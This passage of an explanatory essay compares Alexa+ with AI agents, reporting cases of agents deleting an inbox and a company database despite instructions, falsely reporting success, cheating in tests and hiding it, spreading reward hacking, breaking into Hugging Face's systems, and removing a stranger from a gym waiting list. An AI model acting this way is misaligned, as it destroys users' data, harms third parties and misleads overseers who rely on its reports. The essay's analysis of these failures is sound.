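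`TurnOn(device = bathroom fan, duration = 15 minutes)`

A programmer had already written and tested the part that switches the fan off. Alexa+ instead told the reviewer that it needed to create a routine, which in outline requires two commands:

`turn on the fan now`

`turn off the fan in 15 minutes`

Alexa+ behaved inconsistently across a dozen attempts. Sometimes it created the routine but never ran it, and other times it said "Sure", turned the fan on and left it on. A missing second command would explain why the fan kept running, but Amazon has not published the commands its model wrote.

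The unpredictability that Amazon admitted to makes this harder to fix. Language models are unpredictable because they usually pick each word partly at random from the likely ones. Companies could suppress the randomness, Riedl said, but the assistant would then be worse at conversation and bedtime stories. Google partly separates home control from conversation, using a tightly constrained model for the home and a freer one, Gemini Live, for talking.

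The fixed design's limits also helped it. When Pogue asked for a plumber, Alexa+ displayed four answers about timing, including "ASAP". He said "ASAP" aloud, and Alexa+ replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." A slot-filling system could have listened for only those four answers.

Amazon now tells customers that they needn't memorise commands and can just remark that a room is dark (Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*). The old Alexa would not have acted on that remark. But an assistant that can connect "damp" with a fan can also mistakenly connect a lamp with the heating, and it is less likely to say that it doesn't understand. Part of Amazon's remedy is to add more defined functions. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Amazon released tools that let makers of smart-home devices build deeper controls into Alexa+. The same release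 added a wallet for paying for bookings by voice, which let Alexa+ spend money while some owners still had trouble using it to control their lights.

### Fifty steps at 99%

The fan needed two steps, but an agent planning a holiday might need fifty. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and every step has to succeed, the chance of finishing correctly is

`0.99^50 ≈ 0.61`

| Success rate per step | One step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
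|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 8% |

To finish fifty steps correctly 99% of the time, an agent could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one. But an agent that clicks the wrong date may see the error in the next screenshot and go back. If it corrected half its mistakes, the 61% would rise to about 78%. One mistake can also cause others, as with the misheard alarm time that would also spoil a taxi booking. The later mistakes are harder to spot because they are consistent with the first.

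Voice assistants rarely failed partway through a task because most requests ended after one action. When Alexa did not understand a request, it usually changed nothing. An agent that fails at step 30 has already taken 29 steps, some of which may have cost money.

### An inbox and a database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to work on her email and told it to confirm before acting. She had already tried it on a dummy inbox. On her real inbox, it ignored the instruction and kept deleting messages until she switched off her Mac. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article by the British accountants' institute ICAEW, quotes her post about "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox".

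Yue, who works on AI safety, said the failure happened because her real inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software around it has to shorten or drop older material. The agent lost her instruction to confirm this way. The test on the small inbox could not have revealed the problem, because it didn't involve enough text to push the instruction out. She called it a "rookie mistake", which seems harsh, since she had taken the careful step of testing the agent first.

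The second case happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS used Cursor, a programming agent running on Anthropic's Claude, for system support. The agent deleted a company database in nine seconds. The founder, Jeremy Crane, was monitoring it but could not stop it.

Crane then asked the agent why. Its reply quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them, and added, "I violated every principle I was given." Journalists often quote such confessions, but they are weak evidence. A model writes its explanation afterwards, the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation need not match whatever produced the deletion. The quoted rule also concerns commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so read literally it may not have covered a database. The confession does show that the agent had at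 least one written rule about irreversible actions, and that the rule did not prevent the deletion.

Both cases rest mainly on the owners' accounts, though the owners had reason to know what had happened and one of them blamed herself. In both, an instruction was supposed to protect the data, but the agent could still delete it. A photographer in Greece lost the contents of a hard drive in much the same way in 2025, after asking Google's Antigravity to sort his files.

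The cause of a failure is sometimes disputed. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had disrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours. Amazon replied that somebody had misconfigured the permissions, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon may be right, but most deletions by agents also happen when a program uses access it should not have had.

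Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts and sorts them with a language model. It labels 622 (17.2%) as destructive actions. Across all the complaints, nearly four in five described no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, while 121 described severe harm. The reports are unverified and come from sites popular with programmers, such as GitHub and Hacker News. They show that Yue's experience was not unique, but not how often agents delete things.

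### "The song should be playing now"

Pogue asked Alexa+ for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got two other jazz recordings. On the third attempt the screen went blank, and after 23 seconds of silence he asked whether it had crashed. Alexa+ said that it was running fine and that the song should be playing. He later figured out that it had his Spotify account listed as a free one, which can't play single songs on request. Alexa+ also announced a new playlist of Broadway opening numbers and then played a finale. It could not create playlists on Spotify.

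The older design made this kind of false report less likely, because a function carried out the action and then supplied the reply. The reply could still be wrong, for instance if a smart plug had lost its connection. But a language model can write "Sure" or "I've created a fresh playlist" whether or not it has sent the command, because these replies are only text.

Users can easily notice when a voice assistant plays the wrong song, but if an agent falsely reports that it requested a refund, the user may not find out until the deadline has passed. False reports also weaken other safeguards, because people who supervise agents often rely on the agent's own summary, as Geoffrey Fowler would have done if his card company had not sent him an alert.

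Asking an agent whether it cheated may not help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models. All five cheated at some point, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat. It counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. AISI used another model to look for violations and treats the results as minimum figures because that model may have missed some.

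### Passing the check without doing the work

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the test of success without doing the task. For example, an agent told to get someone's unread emails down to zero could mark them all as read, which meets the target but doesn't help the user. Developers often train agents by rewarding results that software can check automatically, and if faking a result is easier than producing it, the training can reward the fake.

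In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test has 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

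| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in the table mean little, but margins that size can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. The average also doesn't show how the cheating was spread across scenarios. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

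None of these rates shows how often an agent would cheat on a household errand, because researchers choose scenarios where cheating is possible. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 models that could skip checks or tamper with the scoring, reported a much narrower range of rates, from 0% to 13.9%. Gray Swan's figures suggest that developers can reduce cheating, since Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. They also mean that a shopper's risk depends on which model the product uses, and few shoppers know which one it is.

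Cheating can also spread between agents that work together, whereas an Echo that misheard its owner had no effect on the Echo next door. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

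The most serious known case also came from a test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

### An old fault with wider access?

A sceptic could reply that agents have the same old fault as voice assistants, but with tools that can do more damage. Alexa sent a couple's conversation to an employee in Seattle although nobody had asked it to. Overeagerness, or doing more than the user asked, is also the largest category in the Reward Hacking in the Wild collection, at 43.4% of reports. The history of add-ons supports part of this argument, since dishonest voice skills did little known harm, while malicious agent skills could steal all the passwords on a laptop.

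The argument works best for deletions. Anyone who had spent years watching voice assistants pick the wrong function could have predicted that an assistant able to delete email would sometimes delete the wrong email. But they could not have predicted Yue's case in any detail, because the agent lost an earlier instruction, and voice assistants handled only one request at a time.

Voice assistants' failures are a much poorer guide to a case that Tuquero describes. In August 2026 someone told an AI assistant to book a gym class. The assistant booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which moved its user up a place. With the same access to the booking system, the original Alexa might have misheard the day and booked the wrong class. It would not have removed a stranger from the list unless a developer had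 written a function for that and Alexa had matched the request to it. Unlike Alexa in Portland, which misheard what people wanted, the gym assistant apparently understood what its user wanted and found an unacceptable way to get it.

Wider access and planning both made that possible, but the voice-assistant record contains no examples of planning. It also contains no cheating, which requires a goal, some choice about how to reach it and a check that the system can fool. Programs built to maximize a score gave better warnings, and their developers had more reason to expect cheating than developers of voice assistants did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the agents to a chess program that beats him: it is "just a program pursuing its objectives".

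Russell also says that agents may go rogue when they take actions their instructions don't spell out. That would be too broad as a definition, because people use agents to avoid spelling out every step, such as closing the postcode pop-up. The line between a useful extra step and an unwelcome one depends on what the user would have agreed to, and companies are moving it. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told Fortune that once Alexa knows a household's grocery habits it "can just order ahead of time for you" (Gerut, 2025). With that feature switched on, an order that nobody placed could be a fault or the product working as designed, and the owner would have to check whether the household needed the groceries to tell which.
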